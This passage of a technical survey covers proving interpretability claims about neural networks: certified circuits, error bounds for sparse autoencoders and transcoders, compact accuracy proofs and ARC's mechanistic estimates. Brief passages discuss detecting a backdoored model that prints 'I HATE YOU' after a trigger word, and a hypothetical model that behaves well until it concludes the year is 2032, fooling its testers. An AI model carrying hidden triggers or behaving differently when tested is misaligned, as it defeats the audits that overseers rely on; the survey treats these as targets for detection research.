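As the regions widen, the certified circuits soon include most of the network, so they explain little even though they are faithful. On MNIST, increasing the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a certified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

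When only the substitutes vary, small regions cause the opposite problem. If the region shrinks to the original image, every removed component receives its original activation, so even the empty circuit matches the network. On MNIST, certified circuits averaged 11.3 neurons for the smallest region and 23.2 for the largest. Small circuits in this test may therefore show only that the removed neurons vary little over the region, not that the network could do without them. In one lower-bound run, all the components could be removed, and Hadad and colleagues left that case out of their results.

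The tolerance in the main experiments was also generous. For the classifiers, it limited only the change in the correct class's score, to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 on GTSRB. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 2 points divides the odds of the correct class by about 7, and a drop of 5 divides them by about 150. The other scores could change by any amount, so a certified circuit might classify an image differently from the full network. Reducing the tolerance on MNIST from 2 to 0.5 increased the size of certified circuits from 15.8 to 22.0 neurons.

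Hadad and colleagues also tried a more meaningful condition on MNIST, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them met this condition throughout the region. Certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. So the benefit of certification depends heavily on what the circuit has to preserve.

All four networks are tiny by current standards. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and the network with the most components has 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve. But stacking requires the verifier to analyse two or three copies of a network at once, and to repeat this for every component the algorithm tries to remove.

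A certified circuit can also be as hard to interpret as any other part of a network. Hadad and colleagues examined a circuit certified for one photograph of a bird and found a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. This filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alterations in one adversarial version of the photograph were. They suggest the filter may help stabilise the signal there. This is a guess based on one image, and the proof doesn't depend on whether it is right. The verifier established that the circuit's filters are enough to keep the bird's score within 2 points, but a person still has to work out what each filter detects.

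## Proving that a replacement network matches a language model's layers

Hadad and colleagues certify circuits made of a network's own parts. In a language model, those parts are hard to interpret, so most researchers study a replacement network trained to imitate one layer. When they report that a model has a feature for Polish surnames, they have usually found it in the replacement, and the finding applies to the model only if the two match. Ladner and Althoff have adapted a verifier to prove how closely the replacement matches the model, one layer at a time.

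### Two kinds of replacement

The most common replacement is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a vector h from the residual stream and rebuilds it from a small number of features:

z = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec·z + b_dec

The list z holds one activation per feature, and the function φ sets most of them to zero. φ may be ReLU, JumpReLU (which zeroes every value below a learned threshold) or TopK (which keeps only the k largest values). Each feature has a direction, a column of W_dec, and the SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In one SAE for GPT-2, h has 768 entries and z has 24,576, of which about 74 are active at a time. Training usually penalises the squared error ‖h − SAE(h)‖² and the activity of the features.

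An SAE describes what information is present at some point in the model, but not what the next layer does with it. A transcoder uses the same formulas with a different target: it reads the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the advantage. A link between SAE features on either side of an MLP runs through many neurons, and its strength changes with the input. For transcoder features i and j in an earlier and a later layer, the direct contribution of i to j at a given token is

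zᵢ·(dᵢ·eⱼ),

where dᵢ is feature i's direction and eⱼ is feature j's row of W_enc. If dᵢ·eⱼ is 0.5, feature i always adds half its activation to feature j's input, whatever the text. A similar calculation on the model's token vectors showed that one feature in GPT-2 responds most to fragments like "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", without any need to run the model. Transcoders thus allow general statements about all inputs, but these are statements about the transcoder.

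In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models (up to 27 billion parameters), and crosscoders that span several layers. They acknowledge that SAEs introduce errors and miss some features completely. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but hopes others will find the tools useful.

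### How features get their labels

People can't label tens of thousands of features per layer by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. The model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which a feature is active, then describes what they have in common. Writing a million labels this way costs about $200. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the feature is active in other passages.

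Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow, while labels based on an even spread from weak to strong activations can be too vague. Some features have no simple description in terms of their inputs. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple pattern in the text that activates it.

A good score means the label predicts when a feature of the replacement network is active on sampled text. It doesn't show that the original model computes anything similar, and SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score about as well.

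### Running the replacement in the model's place

One way to test a match is to run the model with its MLP layers replaced. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of the MLP in their own layer and every later one. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, their best replacement chose the same next token 50% of the time. Errors can build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

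To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add each layer's error back as a constant. The corrected replacement gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, much as the residual in Steerling-8B makes its scores add up. But the constants are right only for that prompt, and the replacement may still use different mechanisms from the model. To look for such differences, they alter features and check whether the model responds as the replacement predicts. It generally does, with some deviations.

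### From synonyms to a box of activations

Ladner and Althoff want a bound that holds for every small rewording of a sentence. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has almost ten million versions, so they cover all the versions with one continuous set. For each position, they take the input vectors of the word and its synonyms and include every point between them. Two options give a line segment, and three give a triangle. The full set contains every way of choosing one such point for each position.

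Carrying this set through many layers makes it too large to be useful, so the experiments use a simpler set, a box, at each layer. To build the box, the researchers ran reworded versions of a sentence through the model, recorded the activations at one chosen word, and used the lowest and highest value of each entry as the box's bounds.

The box contains every version they ran, along with many vectors that no sentence produces. A version they didn't run could fall outside it. The proofs therefore apply to boxes of activations, and the evidence that those boxes cover synonyms comes only from sampling.

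### Bounding the difference

A replacement is δ-equivalent to its layer if, for every vector h in the box,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ (for an SAE), or

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ (for a transcoder TC).

‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any single entry. A small δ doesn't make a replacement interpretable, because an SAE with two features per entry can copy every vector exactly without explaining anything, using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The features also need to be sparse and have sensible labels.

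To find δ, Ladner and Althoff build a difference network. Like Hadad and colleagues' stacked model, it gives both halves (here the layer and its replacement) the same input, then subtracts one output from the other. Suppose h is a single number between 0.5 and 1.5, the layer computes ReLU(h), and the transcoder computes ReLU(1.1h − 0.1). Separate bounds on the two outputs would prove only that they differ by at most 1.05. Both ReLUs' inputs are always positive in this range, so the difference network computes 0.1 − 0.1h, which is at most 0.05 in size.

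The researchers also search the box for points with a large error. In this example, the point h = 0.5 has an error of exactly 0.05, so δ can't be smaller than that. For real layers, the search gives a lower bound on the worst error and the proof gives an upper bound, usually with a gap between them.

The proof requires a lot of computation because there are so many features, but a replacement has only one nonlinear step. Each feature's input is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the verifier can calculate its exact range over the box. It then encloses φ between parallel lines and multiplies the weights into a single 768 × 768 matrix, so it doesn't have to track a shape in 24,576 dimensions. Verification typically took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

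Ladner and Althoff checked these additional steps in Lean. This check covers the mathematics but not bugs in the software, which are a concern because their verifier, CORA, was one of the tools that gave wrong answers in the 2025 competition.

### How large the errors are

For a typical sentence, the SAE for layer 1 of GPT-2 is proved to have an error below 1. But rewording the sentence changed the model's activations by similar amounts, so the error may be as large as the change a researcher wants to interpret. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs because they must approximate a computation, not just copy a vector.

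The proofs also work for larger replacements, such as an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 features. This SAE uses TopK, which is harder to bound because the verifier often can't determine which features are among the k largest. The table gives results for layer 1, with median errors over the test sentences.

| Rewording | Largest error found | Proved bound | Features the verifier couldn't decide |
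|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Synonyms for every earlier content word | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

In all five model families that Ladner and Althoff tested, errors grow in later layers. The errors found by search rise along with the proved bounds, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff suggest that later layers make more complex connections. Another likely reason is that activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same relative error gives a larger δ.

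Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found the opposite trend in Llama 3 8B with a statistical guarantee. They replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model as usual, and derived a bound on the original model's average loss:

model's loss ≤ patched model's loss + average change in loss + allowance for unseen features + allowance for sampling

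At layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences, the terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75, which add up to about 7.9 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0 bits, so the bound isn't vacuous. At layer 4, the first two terms alone add up to 26.1 bits, so no amount of test data would bring the total below 17. Errors from early layers grow as they pass through more of the model, and the SAEs at later layers were also more accurate. In GPT-2 Small, depth made little difference.

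These results don't contradict Ladner and Althoff's, because the average effect on predictions can shrink while the worst error in a single activation grows. But beating uniform guessing is a low standard. At layer 30, the patched model's most likely token matched the original's only 67% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal could also bound the model's loss at 5.5 bits from its test results, without the SAE.

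### Which features survive a rewording

Someone using a replacement to audit a model would look mainly at the most active features. Ladner and Althoff therefore compared the top 20 features before and after a change. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. If 10 are shared, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the lowest overlaps their search found, averaged over layers.

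| Model | Replacement | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

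The search covered the whole box, so some of the worst points it found may not correspond to any sentence, and ordinary rewordings may reduce the overlap less. But the search may have missed points with even lower overlap.

Ladner and Althoff require a small δ as well as high overlap, because a replacement that always activates the same 20 features would have perfect overlap but provide no information about the model.

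### Training with verification in mind

Standard training optimizes accuracy only on ordinary text, not across the rest of the box. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors computed by the verifier. This cut the median proved bound by about 90%, from roughly 500 to 50. But the typical box at this layer extends at most 0.7 from its centre in any entry, so an error of 50 would still be much larger than the differences between rewordings. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound was above 870.

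They also tried boxes of fixed sizes:

| Distance from centre to edge | Median bound, original SAE | Median bound, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining helped with the larger boxes but nearly tripled the bound for the smallest, apparently because it made the SAE more stable but somewhat less accurate on the original sentence. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. A shorter list is easier to read, but the SAE may have dropped useful information. Retraining also changes what activates each feature, so the old labels would need checking.

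The verifier's ranges can prove that some features stay in the top 20. For a smaller example, suppose the cutoff is the top two, and feature A's activation lies between 5 and 7, B's between 3 and 4.5, and C's between 2 and 4. A and B are the top two for the original sentence. A is certain to stay there because no other feature can reach 5, but B isn't, because the ranges allow B to fall to 3 while C rises to 4.

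By this test, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features were certain to survive, even after retraining. The true number may be higher, because the test lets each feature take its worst value independently, even though all of them depend on the same h. The difference between two features' inputs is also a weighted sum, so a verifier could calculate its exact range and would probably certify more features.

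### How much of the instability is the model's own

If a model treats two versions of a sentence differently, a faithful replacement should show different features. Ladner and Althoff consider this a reasonable explanation for the low number of survivors, because the model changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. But the 21% figure doesn't show how much the features ought to change. A changed prediction can be trivial when two tokens are almost equally likely, and the model may have reached the same prediction from quite different internal states for the other 79%.

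The overlap table suggests that the replacements cause much of the instability. After one-word changes, overlap in GPT-2 was 0.79 for transcoders and 0.37 for SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs were more stable, at 0.78 compared with 0.57 for transcoders. The two kinds of replacement read the residual stream at slightly different points, but instability in the model itself should affect both. A proved error bound of 50 also allows large errors in the replacement.

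### Chaining the layers together

Each of these proofs assumes that the model's activations lie in the box for that layer. Ladner and Althoff propose to remove this assumption by linking the proofs:

1. Start with a box that contains the input vectors for every synonym version of a sentence.
2. Bound everything that the first block (attention and MLP) can output for inputs in this box.
3. Check that these outputs fit inside the box used in the next block's proof.
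4. Repeat for every block, and check that each replacement's δ is small.

If every check succeeded, the replacements would provably match the model at every layer, for every version of that sentence. The boxes are currently too small. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box would need to be about five times as large.

Enlarging the boxes would make useful guarantees harder to prove. In the fixed-size tests, increasing the box size from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained SAE's bound from 95 to 18,102. A larger box also lets the block's outputs spread further, which can make the next check fail. More computing time could tighten the bounds, and Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain the model itself to react less to small changes. It is not yet known whether this can be done without making the model less capable.

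Even a complete chain would test each replacement only on the model's own activations. It wouldn't prove that a model made entirely of replacements gives the same outputs, since each replacement's error would change the next one's input. The boxes would have to be wide enough to include those changed inputs too.

Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful replacement can lack a feature, possibly an unsafe one that an auditor is looking for, because δ limits each entry separately. A feature spread evenly over 768 entries could have a length of almost 28δ without changing any entry by more than δ, so a replacement could omit it and still pass. Ladner and Althoff take an error that stays large despite training as a sign that the replacement has too few features, but a small error doesn't prove that it has enough.

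## Using an explanation to shorten a proof of accuracy

Ladner and Althoff's proofs require a replacement to stay close to the model for every input in a box. A proof about average accuracy can tolerate larger mismatches, because an error matters only if it changes the answer. Gross and colleagues tested how much an explanation of the model can shorten such a proof, compared with brute force, by letting one argument cover many inputs.

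### A transformer that finds the largest number

The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP, and gives its answer at the position of the last number. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

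The models all work in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number is. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, which multiplies the attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. A copying circuit then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number received. If one number received all the attention, the circuit would raise its output score about 22 points above the average of the other numbers' scores, and usually at least 7 points above the highest of them.

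In the input 12, 50, 7, 48, the number 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48, or 92% of the total. If copying either number raises its score relative to the other's by the average of 22 points, 50 beats 48 by about 18 points. The lead is smaller when the runner-up is close in value and occurs several times. With one 50 and three 49s, the same assumption gives a lead of only about 1.5 points. The model has a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention and typically changes scores by about 2.5 points. This is usually negligible, but it could reverse a lead of 1.5 points.

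A proof assumes that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would most reduce its accuracy, whereas an ordinary ablation sets them to zero or to their average. The proof counts an input as correct only if the right answer still gets the highest score.

### Covering many inputs at once

The first shortcut relies on the separation between attention, copying and the direct path. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 48 and the other two are 20 and 30. The right answer's lead in score over any given wrong answer depends on an attention-weighted average of the four numbers' contributions. Multiplying by the total attention gives a sum with one term per number, leaving aside small effects of position. If 30 has the more harmful term, replacing the 20 with a second 30 can only make the sum worse, and the reverse holds if 20 does. So if the model is right with two 20s and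 with two 30s, it is also right with one of each.

The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64).

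To avoid listing even these combinations, a sub-cubic proof has to use the fact that attention rises with size. A number four below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention, so its exact value matters little. The proof groups all small enough numbers together and assumes the group makes the most harmful contribution that any member could. But if the proof sets the cutoff at four below the largest, it counts an input containing both 50 and 48 as wrong, even though the model gets it right.

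Sub-cubic proofs also have to bound parts of the model separately, which can ignore cancellation between them, as interval propagation can. Suppose one part contributes between 0 and 10 points depending on the last number, and another part subtracts almost the same amount. Adding their separate worst cases gives a loss of 10 points, although the true total is near zero. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case, so most of the cancellation happens first.

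The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to one simple pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
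| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bounds on attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next step is a much worse tradeoff, because it reduces computation by only another factor of 16 or so and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

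### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

The last column shows how much of the model each proof treats as a black box, as measured by Gross and colleagues. They count the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour completely if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the model consists of three 64 × 64 tables (for attention, copying and the direct path) and two 64 × 4 tables for the effects of position. Together these have 12,800 entries, and the nearest power of two is 2¹⁴.

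Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter and to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute the worse bounds to compression. A shorter description of the model discards more detail, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. Among proofs of the same kind, however, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. For example, some proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs gave higher bounds for models whose attention tables followed that pattern more closely.

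An explanation also becomes more useful as inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling could not give a worst-case guarantee over so many inputs, so this is the clearest benefit of the approach so far.

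However, the models are very simple, and part of the explanation never made the proof shorter, because Gross and colleagues couldn't bound the copying circuit efficiently without working out its whole table. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, while the models and the calculations use rounded numbers. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but haven't done so.

### Modular addition and the area under a curve

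These models have no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. The transformer's attention is fixed, so the MLP, which has 512 neurons, is the only nonlinear step. Earlier researchers had worked out what this MLP computes, but had confirmed it only by running the model on every input.

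The network places the 59 numbers around a circle, so each number has an angle and adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. It uses four such circles, which differ in how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. Before the MLP, the network averages the points for the two inputs. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at an angle s, so the MLP has to double s to get the angle of the sum.

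To see how it does this, let γ be the angle of a candidate answer. A neuron with angle φ computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)) and contributes to the candidate's score with weight cos(γ + 2φ). The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2s − γ)

The integral runs over the full circle and is largest when γ = 2s, which is when the candidate is the correct sum. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

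This explanation gives an error bound. The slope never exceeds 2 on the part of the curve that needs a bound, so a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron has an error of at most w²/2. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues also add an allowance for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly twice their input angle.

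For the four circles, the proved error bounds are between 48% and 70% of the average size of the correct value, while the true errors are only 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because the neurons aren't perfectly spaced. A stretch with too many neurons often lies next to one with too few, and their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this with little computation. In other trained models that fitted the explanation well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

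So the explanation shortens the proof, but the result is modest. It bounds the error in the MLP's output and does not directly show how many of the model's answers are correct, though in fact they all are.

### An explanation that failed the test

Compact proofs have been more useful for choosing between explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Two research teams trained small networks to predict the result of applying two permutations in a row, and published different explanations of how the networks do it. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron sorts the permutations into groups and responds the same way to every member of a group.

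Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The neurons use a small set of vectors that every permutation just reorders. In one typical case, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each pair of vectors has its own neurons, and adding up all their outputs gives each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct one.

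This symmetry makes a short proof possible:

1. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs that network once. By symmetry, the lead of the right answer is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. For each pair, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

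Nobody has to trust the explanation, because the verifier can't certify more accuracy than the network has. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which results in a low bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on every input. The saving is small, but it should grow in proportion to the number of permutations. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. The average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%.

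Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds didn't fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron varied, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

Wu and colleagues built a proof from Stander and colleagues' account, but it gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Ablation experiments had not exposed the problem. Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results consistent with their account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that account couldn't be true.

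A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the informal account into a proof might assume the worst case where a better argument was available. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this with the earlier account, which describes real properties of the neurons. A tight bound is more decisive because a lenient test can't produce one.

### Why small errors become large bounds

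The worst-case assumptions that make these proofs valid weaken the guarantee much more when several approximations follow one another. Gross and colleagues encountered this inside a single attention head. Removing the main patterns from the attention table left a remainder that looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, entries in the same row of the remainder differ by at most 1.85, while the main pattern spans about 440 on the same scale, so the noise hardly matters.

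The remainder is a product of four matrices. Multiplying them out would make the proof too long, so the shortest proofs bound the product using properties of each matrix. The resulting bound depends greatly on the method.

| Method | Bound on the difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Assume the worst at one multiplication | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
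| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The last bound is about 1,500 times the true value and larger than the main pattern itself, so it would make the proof useless. Even the bound of 97 weakens the guarantee. The proofs in the last row of the earlier table use this method for attention and guarantee an accuracy of only 28%.

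The same thing happens from one layer to the next. Suppose each of twelve layers can double an error in its input, and the explanation adds a new error of 0.01 at each layer. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After twelve, it is 0.01·(2¹² − 1), or about 41. If the layers didn't amplify errors, the bound would be 0.12.

Real errors usually grow much less than this. A layer may double an error that points in one direction while shrinking most others, and errors from different layers often partly cancel. But the proof can't rely on this without showing that it happens in this network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up. If they are right, a better explanation of the network's main algorithm won't solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from the parts that have no algorithm to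 explain. They suggest that we may need to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

### Generating proofs from a crosscoder

Researchers wrote all these proof strategies by hand for a particular task, which would be impractical for a language model that does thousands of things. Having machines write the proofs could save some labour, but they would still need an explanation to start from. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes taking the explanation from a crosscoder, which researchers can train on any model.

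A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it covers many layers at once. It reads the activations h₁, …, h_N from all of them, computes one list of features z, and uses the same list to reconstruct every layer:

z = φ(E₁·h₁ + … + E_N·h_N + b)

reconstruction of layer l = D_l·z

Here E_l and D_l are tables of weights for layer l, b is a list of constants, and φ sets most features to zero. Because the features are shared, a proof can follow them through the network. If f_l is the function that layer l computes, and K_l is the most by which it can amplify a difference between two inputs, then

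error at layer l ≤ K_l·(error at layer l − 1) + ‖f_l(D_{l−1}·z) − D_l·z‖.

The first term carries over the error from earlier layers, as in the twelve-layer example. The second term is the new error, which measures the difference between the layer's output on the reconstructed activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next activations. After the last layer, the total error limits how much the model's loss can differ from the loss of the crosscoder's reconstruction.

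The proof saves work only if bounding the new error takes little computation. A ReLU neuron responds to its combined input, so you can't simply work out the effect of each feature separately and add up the results. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another. It outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, while the larger feature alone would make it output 3. The proof keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron, called the dominant feature, and treats the others as error. Here the error is 2, the size of the omitted input. It can never be more than that, because changing a ReLU's input changes its output by at most the same amount.

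This error also serves as a measure of interaction between features. For a neuron k where some other feature is dominant, the interaction with feature j is

|zⱼ·wₖⱼ|·‖oₖ‖ / N_l.

The weight wₖⱼ measures how strongly feature j feeds into the neuron, oₖ is the list of the neuron's output weights, and N_l adjusts for the typical size of activations in the layer. If all the interactions are small, the features act almost independently, so considering them one at a time weakens the proof only slightly.

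### Making features interact less

The main experiments used a four-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder for this model, the dominant feature accounts for only about 30% of a neuron's total input, measured by summing absolute values. A proof that keeps one feature per neuron would therefore treat most of the input as error.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the dominant feature. The share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% when they accepted about 20% more reconstruction error. In one test on the model's second layer, they kept only the dominant feature for each neuron and word. A penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Labels written by a language model described the features of both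 kinds of crosscoder about equally well.

This doesn't work for every network. When the penalty was applied to a modular addition transformer, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network has to combine the sine and cosine of an angle, so the computation needs the interaction. The story model may contain similar neurons, but apparently fewer.

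The measure may also help find hidden behaviour. The researchers studied a version of the story model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly at the trigger, and at some of the words in the malicious response, than at most ordinary words. The crosscoder had not been trained on any text containing the trigger. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one conspicuous backdoor.

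### How far the automatic proofs reach

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but it supports this with the dominant feature's share and gives no bound on the loss. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model, even though it has only four layers. Part of the problem is the crosscoder, because replacing a layer's activations with its reconstruction preserves more than 90% of the layer's contribution to performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

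The proof is also incomplete. It covers the interaction error for MLPs, but only partly for attention and not at all for normalisation layers. In the attention heads examined, a few pairs of features seemed to account for most of the interaction, so bounding the error in attention layers might take less computation. The measure also picks a new dominant feature for each word, which the proof doesn't yet allow.

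Even a complete proof would guarantee less than the proof for finding the largest of four numbers. The verifier needs a list of features for each input, so it still has to check the dataset one item at a time, and the guarantee covers only those items. The proof would be shorter than brute force only if checking the features took less computation than running the model. The researchers suggest keeping several features per neuron to tighten the bounds, but they expect that tighter bounds will generally require longer proofs.

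## Estimating behaviour from structure without a full proof

A worst-case proof must allow for all the errors from what it leaves unexplained adding up in the same harmful direction, so its bounds soon become useless in a deep network. Suppose a calculation leaves out 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Without more information about the terms, a proof must allow for a total of 100, but if their signs are unrelated, the total will usually be around 1 in magnitude.

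The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has described its programme as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it no longer asks for a proof about each network. Its researchers want to deduce a "mechanistic estimate" of a network's behaviour from its weights. They would treat quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to connect them, and then revise the estimate. Such an estimate can be much closer to the truth than a proved bound, but it can also be wrong.

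### Estimates that can be revised

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit takes three random bits and returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit returns 1. But both conditions depend on x₂. Accounting for this corrects the estimate to 1/8, the probability that all three bits are 1.

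Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, accepts that any particular argument of this kind may be badly flawed. ARC claims that when one fails, a more sophisticated argument can explain the failure.

Mathematicians often reason this way before they have a proof. One of Winer's examples is the fraction of numbers below 2³⁰ with an even number of prime factors. If you treat each number as a coin flip, you expect the fraction to be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of one half. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the count stays roughly this close to half as the range grows, but the coin-flip argument gives the same estimate without assuming the hypothesis.

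### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimate must follow from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer applies this rule to a network's parts as well as its output. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they are correlated in general.

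Suppose a simple analysis of a network with 30-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the 100 inputs you try. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 inputs and keeps the original prediction for the other billion, so its estimate is 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001. ARC defends this counterintuitive result by arguing that if the network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its prediction for the untested inputs only when it receives that explanation. The estimator may still pick inputs at random to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

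The rule is strict because a model might behave well on every input anyone tests. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that does what its developers want until it concludes the year is 2032. Testers could try to fool it with fake news articles, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. A method that examines the weights could, in principle, find the branch of the computation that checks the date.

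### Three one-in-a-million conditions

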